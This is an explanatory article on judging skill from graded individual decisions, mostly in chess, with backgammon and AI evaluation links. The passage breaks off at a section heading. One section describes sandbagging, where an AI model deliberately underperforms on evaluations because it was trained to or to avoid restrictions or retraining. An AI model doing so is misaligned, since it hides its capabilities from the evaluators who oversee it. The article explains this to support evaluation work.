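# Estimating an agent's true skill from the quality of its individual decisions

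## Judging players by their decisions instead of their results

Skill estimation from individual decisions measures how good someone is at a task by grading each choice they make instead of counting how often they succeed. Statisticians have developed it furthest in chess, where every move of a serious game is recorded and programs now play so much better than any person that they can be used to grade each move. Statisticians can use the grades to estimate how strong a player is and to investigate whether the player had a computer's help. Researchers who evaluate AI models similarly want to know how capable a model is, whether it is underperforming on purpose, and whether a stronger model produced the work submitted under its name.

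### Ratings from results

The ordinary measure of chess strength uses results alone. Arpad Elo, an American physics professor and chess master, worked it out around 1960, and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. Each player has a number, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings gives the score each should expect against the other, where a win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. For a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected score per game is

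E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a player rated 1950 faces one rated 1750, D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76; the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of seminar notes, works through the same calculation. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula doesn't specify the mix of wins, draws and losses, so that score could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

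Under FIDE's regulations (2023), each player's rating changes after a game by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 20 for most established players below 2400. If the 1950 player only draws, they lose 20 × 0.26, or about five points.

Only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, and FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary. By convention, the title of master begins at about 2200. Most grandmasters are rated above 2500, and world champions of the last half-century have been rated around 2800.

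A game's result carries little information about skill, because even a four-hour game yields only one of three outcomes. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) puts the standard deviation of a rating at 94 points after 9 games, 52 after 30 and 28 after 100. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. About 95% of cases fall within two standard deviations, so a nine-game tournament can leave a player's rating almost 190 points too high or too low, nearly the whole gap between the two players in the example above.

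A result also depends on the opponent. Elo notes that an outstanding tournament is just as likely to come from opponents who were off form as from superior play. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, likewise object that players can benefit from luck when opponents blunder, and add that ratings can drift as the pool of players changes. The same rating in 1975 and 2005 may represent different qualities of play, and results alone cannot show whether it does, because most of the players involved never played each other.

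### Grading the moves

Elo considered having a panel of experts score every move of a game and add up the marks, as judges do in gymnastics, but he thought the outcome would be crude and based his system on results instead. Chess magazines had been running a version of the idea as entertainment. In a column called "Solitaire Chess", readers covered up a master's game, guessed each move, earned points that a strong player had assigned to the plausible choices, and looked up their total in a table of playing levels. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master who has done much of the later work on the subject, knew of no attempt to give that table a scientific basis.

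Chess programs, called engines, replaced the panel. An engine searches the possible continuations from a position and gives each available move a value in pawns. A value of +1.00 means the side to move is better off by roughly one pawn. The best engines have ratings above 3600, according to the University at Buffalo notes, about 800 points higher than the best human players. Under the Elo formula, a human that far behind would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games.

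Two simple measures follow from the engine's values. Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move has a value of +0.50 and the player chooses one valued at +0.20, the loss is 30 centipawns. Match rate is the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. A player who plays the engine's first choice twice, then loses 30 centipawns on one move and 10 on the next, has an average loss of 10 and a match rate of 50%.

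Both measures are easy to compute but can easily be misread. Match rate counts a good alternative to the engine's choice as a miss, just like a blunder. Centipawn loss avoids that problem, but Haworth, Biswas and Regan point out in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* that forced moves change both measures, even though a move anyone would have played reveals nothing about skill. They also describe the engine's values as best estimates, which vary from one engine to another and with how far ahead the engine searches.

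The reason to accept these defects is that decisions provide a much larger sample than results. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) observes that a professional may play 50 games in a year and consider that a lot, but that this is a small statistical sample. At about 30 real decisions a game, those games contain 1,500 moves.

But those 1,500 moves give far less information than 1,500 games would, because many moves are too easy to separate a strong player from a middling one. Regan computed ratings on the Elo scale from moves alone, with a margin of error for each. For Anatoly Karpov in the first nine games of the 1984 world championship match, 293 moves gave a rating of 2669, with a 95% range of 185 points either way (2484 to 2854). Elo's table gives a margin of 189 points either way for the results of nine games between equals, which is its worst case. So over a short event, moves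 measure a player's strength about as well as results do, and perhaps less well, since Regan advises widening the ranges by a further 40%. The range narrows only with more moves. The 6,092 moves of the 2012 Wijk aan Zee tournament gave the average level of the whole field to within 42 points.

Precision per game is therefore a weaker argument for grading moves than one might expect from the number of moves. A better argument is that grades provide different evidence from results. A move's grade does not fall because the opponent defended well, or rise because the opponent collapsed. Grading needs no pool of rated players, so it also works on games played before ratings existed. And a statistician can grade any subset of decisions, such as the moves of one game, whereas a result covers only the whole game.

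### The comparison of world champions

In 2006, Guid and Bratko, two computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, tried to determine who was the best chess player of all time. Champions of different eras never played each other, so their results could not settle the question. *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* graded their moves instead, and it brought this approach to wide notice. Guid and Bratko argued that one bad move can lose an otherwise excellent game, so play of completely different quality can lead to the same result.

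Guid and Bratko analysed the 1,397 games that 14 champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik, played in their title matches. A free engine called Crafty searched each position 12 plies deep, a ply being one move by one side. They started at move 12 to exclude memorised openings. They also dropped moves where both the engine's choice and the player's left one side more than two pawns ahead, because a player who is winning easily may sensibly prefer a safe move to the best one. The analysis covered more than 37,000 positions and took 36 computers over ten days. Each champion's score was his mean loss per move, where the loss is the value of Crafty's best move minus the value of the move he played.

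José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with a mean loss of 0.101 pawns. Kramnik followed at 0.106, Karpov at 0.128 and Garry Kasparov at 0.129. Steinitz came last at 0.230. As a check, Guid and Bratko compared the gap between the two players' average errors in a game with who won it. The rank correlation was 0.89, so the player with the lower average error tended to win.

Capablanca was also known for steering games into quiet positions, where there is less to get wrong. Guid and Bratko therefore built a measure of difficulty. Each time Crafty's preferred move changed as it searched deeper, they added the difference in value between its best and second-best moves. A position counts as hard if the engine keeps changing its choice and these differences are large. Of the 14 champions, Capablanca had the easiest positions and Steinitz the hardest. When Guid and Bratko estimated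 how everyone would have done with positions of equal difficulty, Kramnik overtook Capablanca for first place, with an average loss of 0.105 to Capablanca's 0.111. An average loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the player's positions were.

Match rate also depends on the positions a player faces. Guid and Bratko found that champions picked the engine's first choice far more often when it was much better than the second choice. Even after they corrected for this, Capablanca matched the engine on only 57% of moves and Steinitz on 46%.

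ChessBase's *Computer analysis of world champions* carried a review of the study by an expert from Oxford who judged the method unsound, and many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the players it was grading. Guid and Bratko argued in their popular account of the work that the engine's small errors cancel out over so many positions. That is true of random errors, but a systematic bias toward one style of play would not cancel out, because it would favour the same champions every time.

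Guid and Bratko later tested this in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* by running three stronger engines over a large sample of the positions. At every search depth, all three put Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz. A fuller rerun with the engine Rybka 3 produced mostly the same order, but it placed Kasparov above Karpov, reversing Crafty's ranking, and rated Bobby Fischer much more favorably. It seems that a weak engine can separate players of very different skill, while the ranking of close rivals depends partly on the engine. The scores are also meaningful only relative to the engine that produced them, so Kasparov's 0.129 does not mean that Crafty would have gained a pawn on him every eight moves.

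The method's larger gap was that it calculated the loss for a move from only two values, that of the move played and that of the engine's favourite. (Guid and Bratko also recorded the second-best move, but used it only to adjust for difficulty.) A player who finds the best move therefore scores a loss of zero both when five moves are nearly equal in value and when all moves but one lose. Yet, as Regan and Haworth point out, each of five nearly equal moves should have a probability of around 20%, so the choice among them is little evidence of skill, while players choose a standout move far more often. Judging a choice requires knowing the alternatives, and Regan and Haworth went on to build a model that uses the values of all the reasonable moves.

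### Skill, performance and the best an agent can do

Grades of individual decisions can help show how strong an agent (any person or program that makes choices) is. They can also help show whether it is playing above its strength, which may point to outside help, or below it, which may be deliberate. The grades alone are enough to estimate strength, but judging whether an agent is playing above or below its strength requires a separate measure of that strength. A chess player with a long record has an Elo rating for this purpose. An AI model being evaluated for the first time often has no such record, because the evaluation is meant to create it.

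The comparison also requires distinguishing three quantities. Performance is how well an agent did on one occasion. Skill is the level around which its performances vary. Best performance is the highest level it can reach when conditions favour it. Elo assumed that a player's performances in single games follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the rating is an estimate of the average. A player with a true level of 2000 would then play at 2200 or better in about one game in six, and at 2400 or better in about one in 44. A single very good or very bad game is therefore poor evidence that a player cheated or lost on purpose. Players may also differ in how much their performances vary. US Chess (2024), the American federation, has considered publishing a measure of each player's variability, along with the range of ratings at which the player can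 play.

The average is the natural thing to measure for chess ratings, but safety evaluations of AI models are often concerned with the best performance. If a model can give real help with a cyberattack under the right instructions, it matters little that the model usually fails. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. They may reword the instructions, supply worked examples, provide tools, allow many attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks.

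Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. In chess, a sandbagger loses games on purpose to keep a low rating and enter prize sections meant for weaker players. An AI model might sandbag because its developer trained it to fail certain tests, or because it has learned that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining.

A low score on an evaluation is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the elicitation was too weak to bring it out, perhaps because of a confusing answer format or a missing tool. It may also be sandbagging. A high score is easier to interpret. It shows that the model can solve the problems, unless the answers had leaked, the model guessed luckily or something else supplied the solutions. An evaluator can't identify the cause of a low score from the total number of correct answers. They need to examine which questions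 the model got wrong, and how, or find an intervention that raises the score.

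## Measuring what a single move cost

To measure how much a player's moves worsen their position on average, statisticians have to choose an engine, a search depth and which positions to count. Each choice affects the result.

Regan and Haworth used the engine Rybka 3 at a fixed search depth of 13. At each turn it valued up to 50 legal moves, abandoning a move only when it was more than four pawns worse than the best. One game took six to eight hours on a single processor core. A faster method needs only two values per turn. The engine values the position before the player's move, assuming best play, and again after it. The drop between the two values is the loss from that move. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, used this method on 726,120 positions with each of four engines. The loss can be negative, because the second search starts a move further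 on and may show that the player's move was better than the engine's first choice.

Like Guid and Bratko, Regan and Haworth left out memorised openings, in their case the first eight turns of every game. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, skipped the first fifteen. Regan and Haworth also dropped turns where the players were repeating the position, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

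### Correcting for who is ahead

A raw average counts every lost pawn equally. Lichess, a free chess site, gives the standard objection that losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder, but losing 300 when the game is already won makes almost no difference. The effect also appears well inside the three-pawn limit. According to Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), players rated 2600 lose an average of 0.06 pawns per move when the game is level and 0.12 when they are 0.75 pawns ahead. Judged by the raw average alone, these grandmasters play twice as badly when they have a slight advantage.

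There are two possible explanations for why players make larger errors in lopsided positions. People may perceive differences in proportion to the total at stake, as shoppers do with prices, so that a tenth of a pawn looks smaller when one side is already well ahead. Or players may sensibly take more risks when an error would lower their expected score by less. Regan and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by looking at games between players of unequal rating. They found that a 150-point rating advantage was worth about as much as a one-pawn lead, as measured by the engine Stockfish. If players were managing risk, a player with that advantage should be most careful when about a pawn behind, because the two players' chances are then about equal. But the average error was lowest at an engine value of zero, whether the opponent was stronger or weaker, which favours the perception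 explanation. On either explanation, a pawn lost from a winning position is weaker evidence of poor play than a pawn lost from a level one.

Regan and Haworth's correction multiplies each small slice of lost value by 1/(1+x), where x is how many pawns ahead either side is at that point. Integrating to add up the slices gives ln(1+x). A player who drops from 0 to −1 loses ln 2 − ln 1, or about 0.69 scaled units, while a player who drops from +5 to +4 loses ln 6 − ln 5, or about 0.18. (The second case only illustrates the formula, since their sample stopped at three pawns.) They chose the function because it made average error roughly constant across position values in more than 150,000 games, without trying to optimise it. Two-pawn and five-pawn blunders from a level position may be equally fatal, and the correction also reduces the ratio between them from 2.5 to about 1.6.

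Lichess converts the engine's value into a chance of winning instead. With c as the value in centipawns, its formula simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

The drop from 0 to −1 takes the player from 50% to 40.9%, a loss of 9.1 percentage points. The drop from +5 to +4 takes the player from 86.3% to 81.3%, a loss of 5.0 points.

| Engine value before and after | Raw loss | Scaled loss | Loss in win chance |
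|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 9.1 points |
| +3 to +2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 7.5 points |
| +5 to +4 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 5.0 points |

Both corrections discount the pawn lost from a winning position, but the logarithm makes the first loss nearly four times as serious as the last, and the Lichess curve makes it less than twice as serious. The logarithm is based on the errors people make, and the Lichess curve on the results of games between players rated 2300. Regan and colleagues fitted a curve of the same shape to tournament games between mostly stronger players, using an older version of Stockfish. On that curve, losing a pawn from equality lowers the win probability by about 18 points, and losing one from +5 lowers it by about 2.4. A win-probability curve therefore holds only for the kind of player and the engine version it came from.

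Raw and scaled loss can both fit players' ratings closely, so a good fit does not settle which scaling is right. Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* plots average loss against Elo rating for 2.9 million positions. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in raw loss and fitted scaled loss slightly better. Extending the lines to zero error, to estimate the rating of perfect play, gave about 3200 for raw loss and about 3400 for scaled loss. The lower figure was below the published ratings of the engines that graded the moves. Either scale can rank human players, but estimates beyond the human range depend heavily on which one is used.

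Lichess also converts each loss in win chance into an "accuracy" percentage, about 66% for the pawn lost from equality and 80% for the pawn lost from +5. It tuned its whole-game formula to match players' expectations of accuracy, so the figure is better as feedback than as an estimate of skill.

### The difficulty of the position

Scaling corrects for who is ahead but not for how hard it is to find a good move, so quiet positions like Capablanca's still make a player look stronger than they are. Lichess warns that stronger players may not show higher accuracy, partly because they create more complicated positions for both sides. Weaker players are also slower to resign, and long, one-sided endings raise their accuracy.

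Measuring how much difficulty matters requires positions where the right answers are certain. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used chess endgames with at most six pieces on the board. Programmers have solved all of these by working backward from finished games, producing tablebases that list the outcome of every position with best play. The study counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Its data included 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments.

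"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" measures the difficulty of a chess position mainly by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. It then predicts whether a player blundered, using a sample of amateur decisions in which half were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from blunder potential alone were right 73% of the time, and those from all the difficulty measures together 75%. The two players' ratings alone gave only 55%, and the time left on the clock 53%. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures did not improve the predictions.

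Skill still mattered. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model roughly fits the data: a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, with c about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the model gives error rates of about 6% and 1%. If nine in ten are blunders, the tournament players' rate rises to about 8%, worse than the amateurs' rate in the easier position. When they held the position fixed, a player's rating alone predicted blunders correctly 62% of the time on average. Small advantages on each decision add up over a game, so a player rated 1800 can almost always beat one rated 1200 even though their ratings are weak predictors of any one move.

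In a few common positions, higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. Anderson and colleagues could not explain this as deliberate risk-taking, since the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. A single decision can therefore be misleading evidence of a player's skill, even when its quality is judged perfectly.

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so researchers also use the engine to estimate difficulty. Sunde and colleagues measured complexity as the number of positions Stockfish had to examine to reach a search depth of 24, and recorded the gap in value between the best and second-best moves. In about 80,000 moves by players rated 2500 or more, the chance of finding the best move was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional million positions searched, after controlling for the gap and for time. The chance was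 about 13 percentage points higher when the gap was one pawn than when there was no gap.

These measures show what is hard for an engine, which may not be hard for a person. Regan and Haworth found a small example of this mismatch. When several moves tied for best, players chose the one the engine listed first significantly more often. They suspected that this move had looked better at shallow search depths. Park studied the mismatch on a much larger scale in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), using 1,661 opening positions from Lichess games that Stockfish 18 values within 10 centipawns of zero. For each position, Park calculated how far White's actual results differed from what the players' ratings predicted. Park then split the accounts into two non-overlapping groups and found that the differences in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69. A slope of 1 would mean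 that the differences carried over in full, and 0 that they were noise.

The typical difference is small, about two percentage points, or roughly a fifth of a pawn on the Lichess curve. In 71 positions, the difference was at least five points, and in the same direction, in both groups. The side that did worse than expected also took longer over its moves. A second engine, built on different principles, also rated all but one of the positions equal, so an error by Stockfish is unlikely to explain the difference. Park's data cannot show that the positions themselves cause the difference, because the players who choose a particular opening may know it unusually well.

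If the positions are responsible, centipawn loss misses part of what makes a player strong, because it gives no credit for steering an opponent into a position that is equal but hard to play. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a score, Game Intelligence, that is meant to include this skill. The score rises with the game's result and, where ratings are used, with the opponent's rating, and it falls with the expected points the player loses through mistakes. In elite games, Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen both average 157, although Fischer lost 0.75 points per game through mistakes and Carlsen lost 0.66. Ismail infers that Fischer provoked more errors. But including results makes the measure depend on the opponent again, and the grandmasters' scores aren't adjusted for their opponents' ratings, so Fischer may simply have faced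 people who made more mistakes.

### How strong the judge must be

All of these measures depend on the program that supplies the values. Regan and Haworth used Rybka at depth 13, which was at best barely stronger than their best players. They put its strength between 2650 and 2700, based on an estimate by one of its designers, and their top group of players was rated about 2700.

An engine that plays at the player's own level will sometimes mark a good move as a mistake because it fails to find the reason the move works. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) compared professionals' moves with those of an engine restricted to human strength, then used a far stronger engine to grade both. Moves that differed from the restricted engine's choice were not always worse, and they were more often better when the player was behind in the game.

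The measure fails when the player is clearly stronger than the judge. Ismail graded games between engines, and the best version of Stockfish had an average loss of −0.29 points per game, which means it was outplaying the engines that graded it. *8.4.3.4 Overall rating*, in the GNU Backgammon manual, describes a worse case. If the program plays a match against a version of itself that does not look ahead, and that weaker version grades the match, the grades will make the weaker version the favourite, because the moves it plays are the ones it rates best.

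Even so, Regan and Haworth's scaled loss fell steadily among top players, from 0.071 for those rated 2500 to 0.064 at 2600 and 0.056 at 2700. A weak engine such as Crafty can still separate groups of players by their averages. Its evaluation of a single move is less reliable, because its errors can't average out as they do over many moves.

Strong engines also disagree with each other. Regan and colleagues found that Stockfish's values were about 1.5 times as large as those of most other engines at the time. In a comment on *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan wrote that engines choose the same move in 70-odd percent of positions from human games, while the best human match rates were about 58%. Even a player far above human level should therefore not be expected to match an engine 100% of the time, unless that player is using the same engine.

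Some disagreements come from how the engines work. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, which search in very different ways, on a famous composed endgame called Plaskett's Puzzle. Stockfish did better. The same engine can also give different answers at different search depths. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, asks whether it is fair to count a match when the player's move was the engine's first choice at any depth. This gives a player several chances to match on every move, so an investigator should choose the engine and depth before looking at the games.

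### Backgammon error rates

Backgammon players have used this kind of measurement for years. They have more reason to than chess players, because dice make results even less informative. A program values each legal play by its equity, the number of points the player can expect to win, so there is no need to convert from pawns. The standard measure, Performance Rating (PR), is the average equity lost per decision multiplied by 500, so a lower number is better. It excludes forced and obvious decisions.

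Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, calculated how precisely PR can be measured. Over 69,737 of Madsen's own decisions, the average PR was 5.26, with a 95% margin of 0.14 either way. For a single match to 17 points, which contains about 230 decisions, the margin grows to 2.5 either way. A player whose true PR is 5 loses 0.010 points per decision, which GNU Backgammon labels "Advanced". In one such match, the same player's measured loss could be anywhere from 0.005, the border between "World Class" and "Expert", to 0.015, which is "Intermediate". Some matches also contain harder decisions than others, so a bad PR may reflect the difficulty of the decisions.

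As in chess, measurements of error in backgammon depend on choices of method. GNU Backgammon divides the total error by the number of non-trivial decisions, while the older program Snowie divided it by all moves of both players. In about 300 matches, the first method produced rates that averaged 1.4 times those of the second. Zare (2006), in *Normalizing Errors*, compares measuring errors as lost chances of winning the match with converting them to their equivalent in a money game, and considers neither ideal. Error rates are comparable only if the same program produced them under the same counting rules.

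### What another domain must offer

Regan and Haworth's method uses no information about chess except the value of each available move at each turn and the move the player chose. In principle it can work for any task with a list of options, an authoritative value for each one, and a judge that evaluates the options more accurately than the agent does. A task can meet some of these requirements without meeting all of them. A game with hidden cards, for example, has a clear list of options, but their values depend on what the opponents hold.

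Multiple-choice tests come closest. Regan's talk *Time and Difficulty* treats the possible answers as the options and the marks gained or lost as their values. The answer key is then the judge, and no test-taker can outperform it if it is correct. But a key usually gives every wrong answer the same value, so a near miss loses as many marks as a wild guess, whereas a chess engine would give them different values.

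Free-form writing has no list of options, and the judge is often another language model. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk in written commentary on chess moves. An earlier method that used a language model as judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false. The paper instead splits each commentary into separate claims and has a language model check them with chess software, which can establish, for instance, whether a queen attacks a given square. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models under test, so its advantage over the writers came from the software, not from knowing more about chess. Its factual verdicts agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

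Hebbar and colleagues left purely strategic claims out of the accuracy score because the engine could not settle them, and used experts' annotations to check whether a commentary covered the important ideas. They also left moves of middling quality out of their test of whether models could tell good moves from bad ones, because the engine's labels for those moves were unreliable.

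## Turning move choices into a skill rating

Average loss and match rate describe how well a player did in the positions that arose. To turn them into an estimate of skill, a statistician also needs to know how players of each strength would have done in the same positions. Regan and Haworth use a choice model, a formula for the probability that a player of a given skill picks each available move. A statistician can then look for the skill level that best fits the moves a player made.

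### The choice model

For each legal move i, let d_i be its scaled loss, meaning its loss in pawns after the logarithmic correction for who is ahead. The best move is move 0, so d_0 = 0. Two parameters stand for the player, the sensitivity s and the consistency c. They turn each scaled loss into a number between 0 and 1:

y_i = exp(−(d_i/s)^c)

The best move always has y = 1, and worse moves have lower values. A second formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

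p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where all the probabilities add up to 1

The exponent 1/y_i is 1 for the best move and grows as moves get worse. Since p_0 is less than 1, a higher exponent gives a lower probability. No simple formula gives p_0, so a computer tries values until the probabilities add up to 1.

Sensitivity, s, is measured in pawns. When a move's scaled loss equals s, y is 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of c. A player with a low s therefore tends to avoid moves that are only slightly inferior. Consistency, c, matters most for losses larger than s, where a higher c makes y fall faster and large mistakes rarer. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) associates a low s with strategic judgment, as in Anatoly Karpov's play, and a high c with the ability to survive tactical complications, as in Mikhail Tal's.

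The second formula differs from the multinomial logit model that economists normally use, which makes each probability a multiple of the best option's, p_i = p_0 × y_i. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) gives the example of Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose a way to travel to downtown San Francisco, given the time and cost of each. When Regan fitted the standard model to chess games, it grossly underestimated how often players choose the second-best and third-best moves. The version with powers underestimates this only slightly. The blog post *London Calling* (2018) calls the standard model's failure in chess surprising, given how widely other sciences use it.

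The two versions differ most when there are many good moves. If a player rated 2700 has five equally good best moves and an inferior move with a scaled loss of 0.10, the power formula gives the inferior move a probability of about 0.7%, while the multinomial logit formula with the same y gives it about 6%.

### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has only three moves, with scaled losses of 0, 0.10 and 0.50. If the position is level, the inferior moves cost about 0.11 and 0.65 pawns. The values that Regan and Haworth fitted for players rated 2700 are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513. For the second move, d/s is 1.25, 1.25^0.513 is about 1.12, and y is exp(−1.12), or 0.326. The same steps give 0.077 for the third move. The exponents 1/y are then 3.07 and 12.9, so p_0 must satisfy

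p_0 + p_0^3.07 + p_0^12.9 = 1

and the solution is about 0.683. For players rated 1600, with s = 0.168 and c = 0.436, the exponents are only 2.22 and 5.00.

| Scaled loss | Probability at 2700 | Probability at 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.600 |
| 0.10 | 0.310 | 0.322 |
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.078 |

Under the Elo formula, the stronger player should score more than 99% against the weaker one. Yet the two find the best move at similar rates, 68% and 60%, and choose the slightly inferior move almost equally often. The weaker player makes the serious mistake about eleven times as often. This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in their expected scaled loss, which is 0.035 per turn for the stronger player and 0.071 for the weaker.

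Skill therefore shows more in how rarely a player blunders than in how often they find the best move. Finding the best move here multiplies the odds that a player is rated 2700 rather than 1600 by 1.14, while making the serious mistake divides those odds by about 11. About 19 best moves in such positions would be needed to offset one such mistake.

### Fitting the model to rated games

To find s and c for each level of skill, Regan and Haworth collected more than 6,000 games in which both players had ratings within 10 points of a round hundred, such as 2600, or within 15 or 20 points for some of the lower groups. The games came from three periods, 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009, and only the last had enough games between players rated below 2200. Each group had about 5,000 to 25,000 moves, which Rybka 3 evaluated at depth 13.

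The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the full set of observed moves most probable. Regan and Haworth tried it and found that the fitted model's match rates and average losses were not even remotely accurate. This is probably because the model makes rare blunders far too unlikely. If the three-move position also had a move that dropped two pawns from equality, the model would give a 2700 player about a one in 45 million chance of choosing it, but grandmasters blunder far more often than that. One such blunder would lower the log-likelihood as much as 46 best moves, so a few of them could pull the parameters away from values that suit thousands of ordinary decisions.

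Regan and Haworth used percentiles instead. At each turn they lined up the moves from best to worst along a scale from 0 to 1, giving each move a stretch as long as its predicted probability. They then picked a point on the scale, such as 0.30, and counted how often the move played fell below it. If the predictions are right, this should happen 30% of the time. A stretch that contains the point counts partly as below and partly as above. For instance, if the best move has a probability of 0.9 and the player chooses it, the turn counts as one-third below 0.30 and two-thirds above. The best s and c bring the observed shares closest to the expected ones at points all along the scale. Each turn adds at most one to the count, so a very unlikely blunder has little influence.

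Another option was to choose s and c so that the model's match rate and average loss equalled the observed ones. Regan and Haworth rejected this method because it predicted the second-best and lower moves poorly, but Regan fits later versions of the model this way.

The fitted c stayed between 0.43 and 0.545 while s varied more than twofold. Regan and Haworth therefore made c rise in a straight line with rating and fitted s again. These are some of the results for 2006–2009:

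| Elo rating | s | c | Match rate, predicted | Match rate, actual | Scaled loss, predicted | Scaled loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 0.093 | 0.499 | 53.7% | 53.1% | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 51.1% | 50.3% | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 0.117 | 0.122 |
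| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% | 0.133 | 0.137 |

The actual data show the same pattern as the three-move example. From a rating of 1600 to 2700, the match rate rises only from 42.9% to 56.3%, or about 1.2 percentage points per 100 rating points, while the scaled loss falls by more than half. In a nine-game tournament with 270 relevant moves, the match rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points due to chance. That equals about 250 rating points, so match rate alone is a poor guide to skill over a short event.

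The predictions are close, but for players rated below 2700 they slightly overestimate the quality of play, with too many best moves and too little loss. The groups are also not perfectly ordered by rating, since players rated 1900 matched the engine on 45.0% of moves, fewer than the 1800 group.

### Rating inflation

Many players believe that chess ratings have inflated, so that a rating of 2600 takes less skill than it used to. If they were right, players rated 2600 in the 1970s would have played better than players with that rating in 2006–2009, and their fitted s would be clearly lower.

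The quality of play at a given rating stayed about the same over time. For the 2500 group, Regan and Haworth found an s of 0.091 in 1976–1979, 0.092 in 1991–1994 and 0.093 in 2006–2009, which means the earliest players were very slightly better than the latest. The same was true at 2600, but at 2400 and 2300 the earliest players were slightly worse. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no rating inflation and perhaps some deflation. The evidence for deflation is weak because the differences are small and inconsistent across rating groups.

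In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth distinguish two meanings of rating inflation. A 2700 rating now indicates a lower rank than it used to. Nobody had that rating in 1981, when Karpov led the list with 2695, and 45 players had it when they wrote. But the rating still indicates the same level of skill, so they argue that today's players deserve their ratings. One objection is that modern players study with databases and engines, and that Karpov would have played better with the same help. Regan and colleagues reply that they measure only the quality of the moves, regardless of how the players gained their knowledge.

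### From two parameters to one rating

Two players can have different mixtures of s and c and still be equally strong, so the parameters need to be combined into one number. Regan's solution is to give every player the same exam. In the *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan fits s and c to a player's moves, then uses the model to predict how much an agent with those parameters would lose per move on a fixed set of positions. The set comes from the world championship tournaments of 2005 and 2007 and the title match of 2006. A straight line converts the predicted average scaled loss, AE, into an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR):

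IPR = 3571 − 15413 × AE

For example, a predicted loss of 0.0572 gives a rating of 2689, and a loss of 0.0883 gives 2210. Using the same positions for everyone is meant to remove the advantage Capablanca got from playing quiet games. If his positions were easy, the model already predicts few errors in them, so a low average loss does not by itself produce a high rating.

Regan fitted the line to groups rated between 2200 and 2700, and it is less reliable outside that range. The group rated 2000 gets an IPR of only 1909, and even the widened 95% range around that figure does not reach 2000. At the other end, the line gives perfect play a rating of 3571. As a check, Regan notes that a player rated 2800 who could draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent would score 1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points under the Elo formula. Published engine ratings have since passed 3600,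 so 3571 is better read as a result of this line and its grading engine than as an upper limit on chess ratings.

Wilhelm Steinitz and Johannes Zukertort had a combined IPR of 2338 in their 1886 title match, which predates the Elo system. That is well below the IPRs of modern championship matches. Regan and colleagues see a steady rise in IPRs over the history of the game, much like the improvement of records in other sports.

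### How many moves a rating needs

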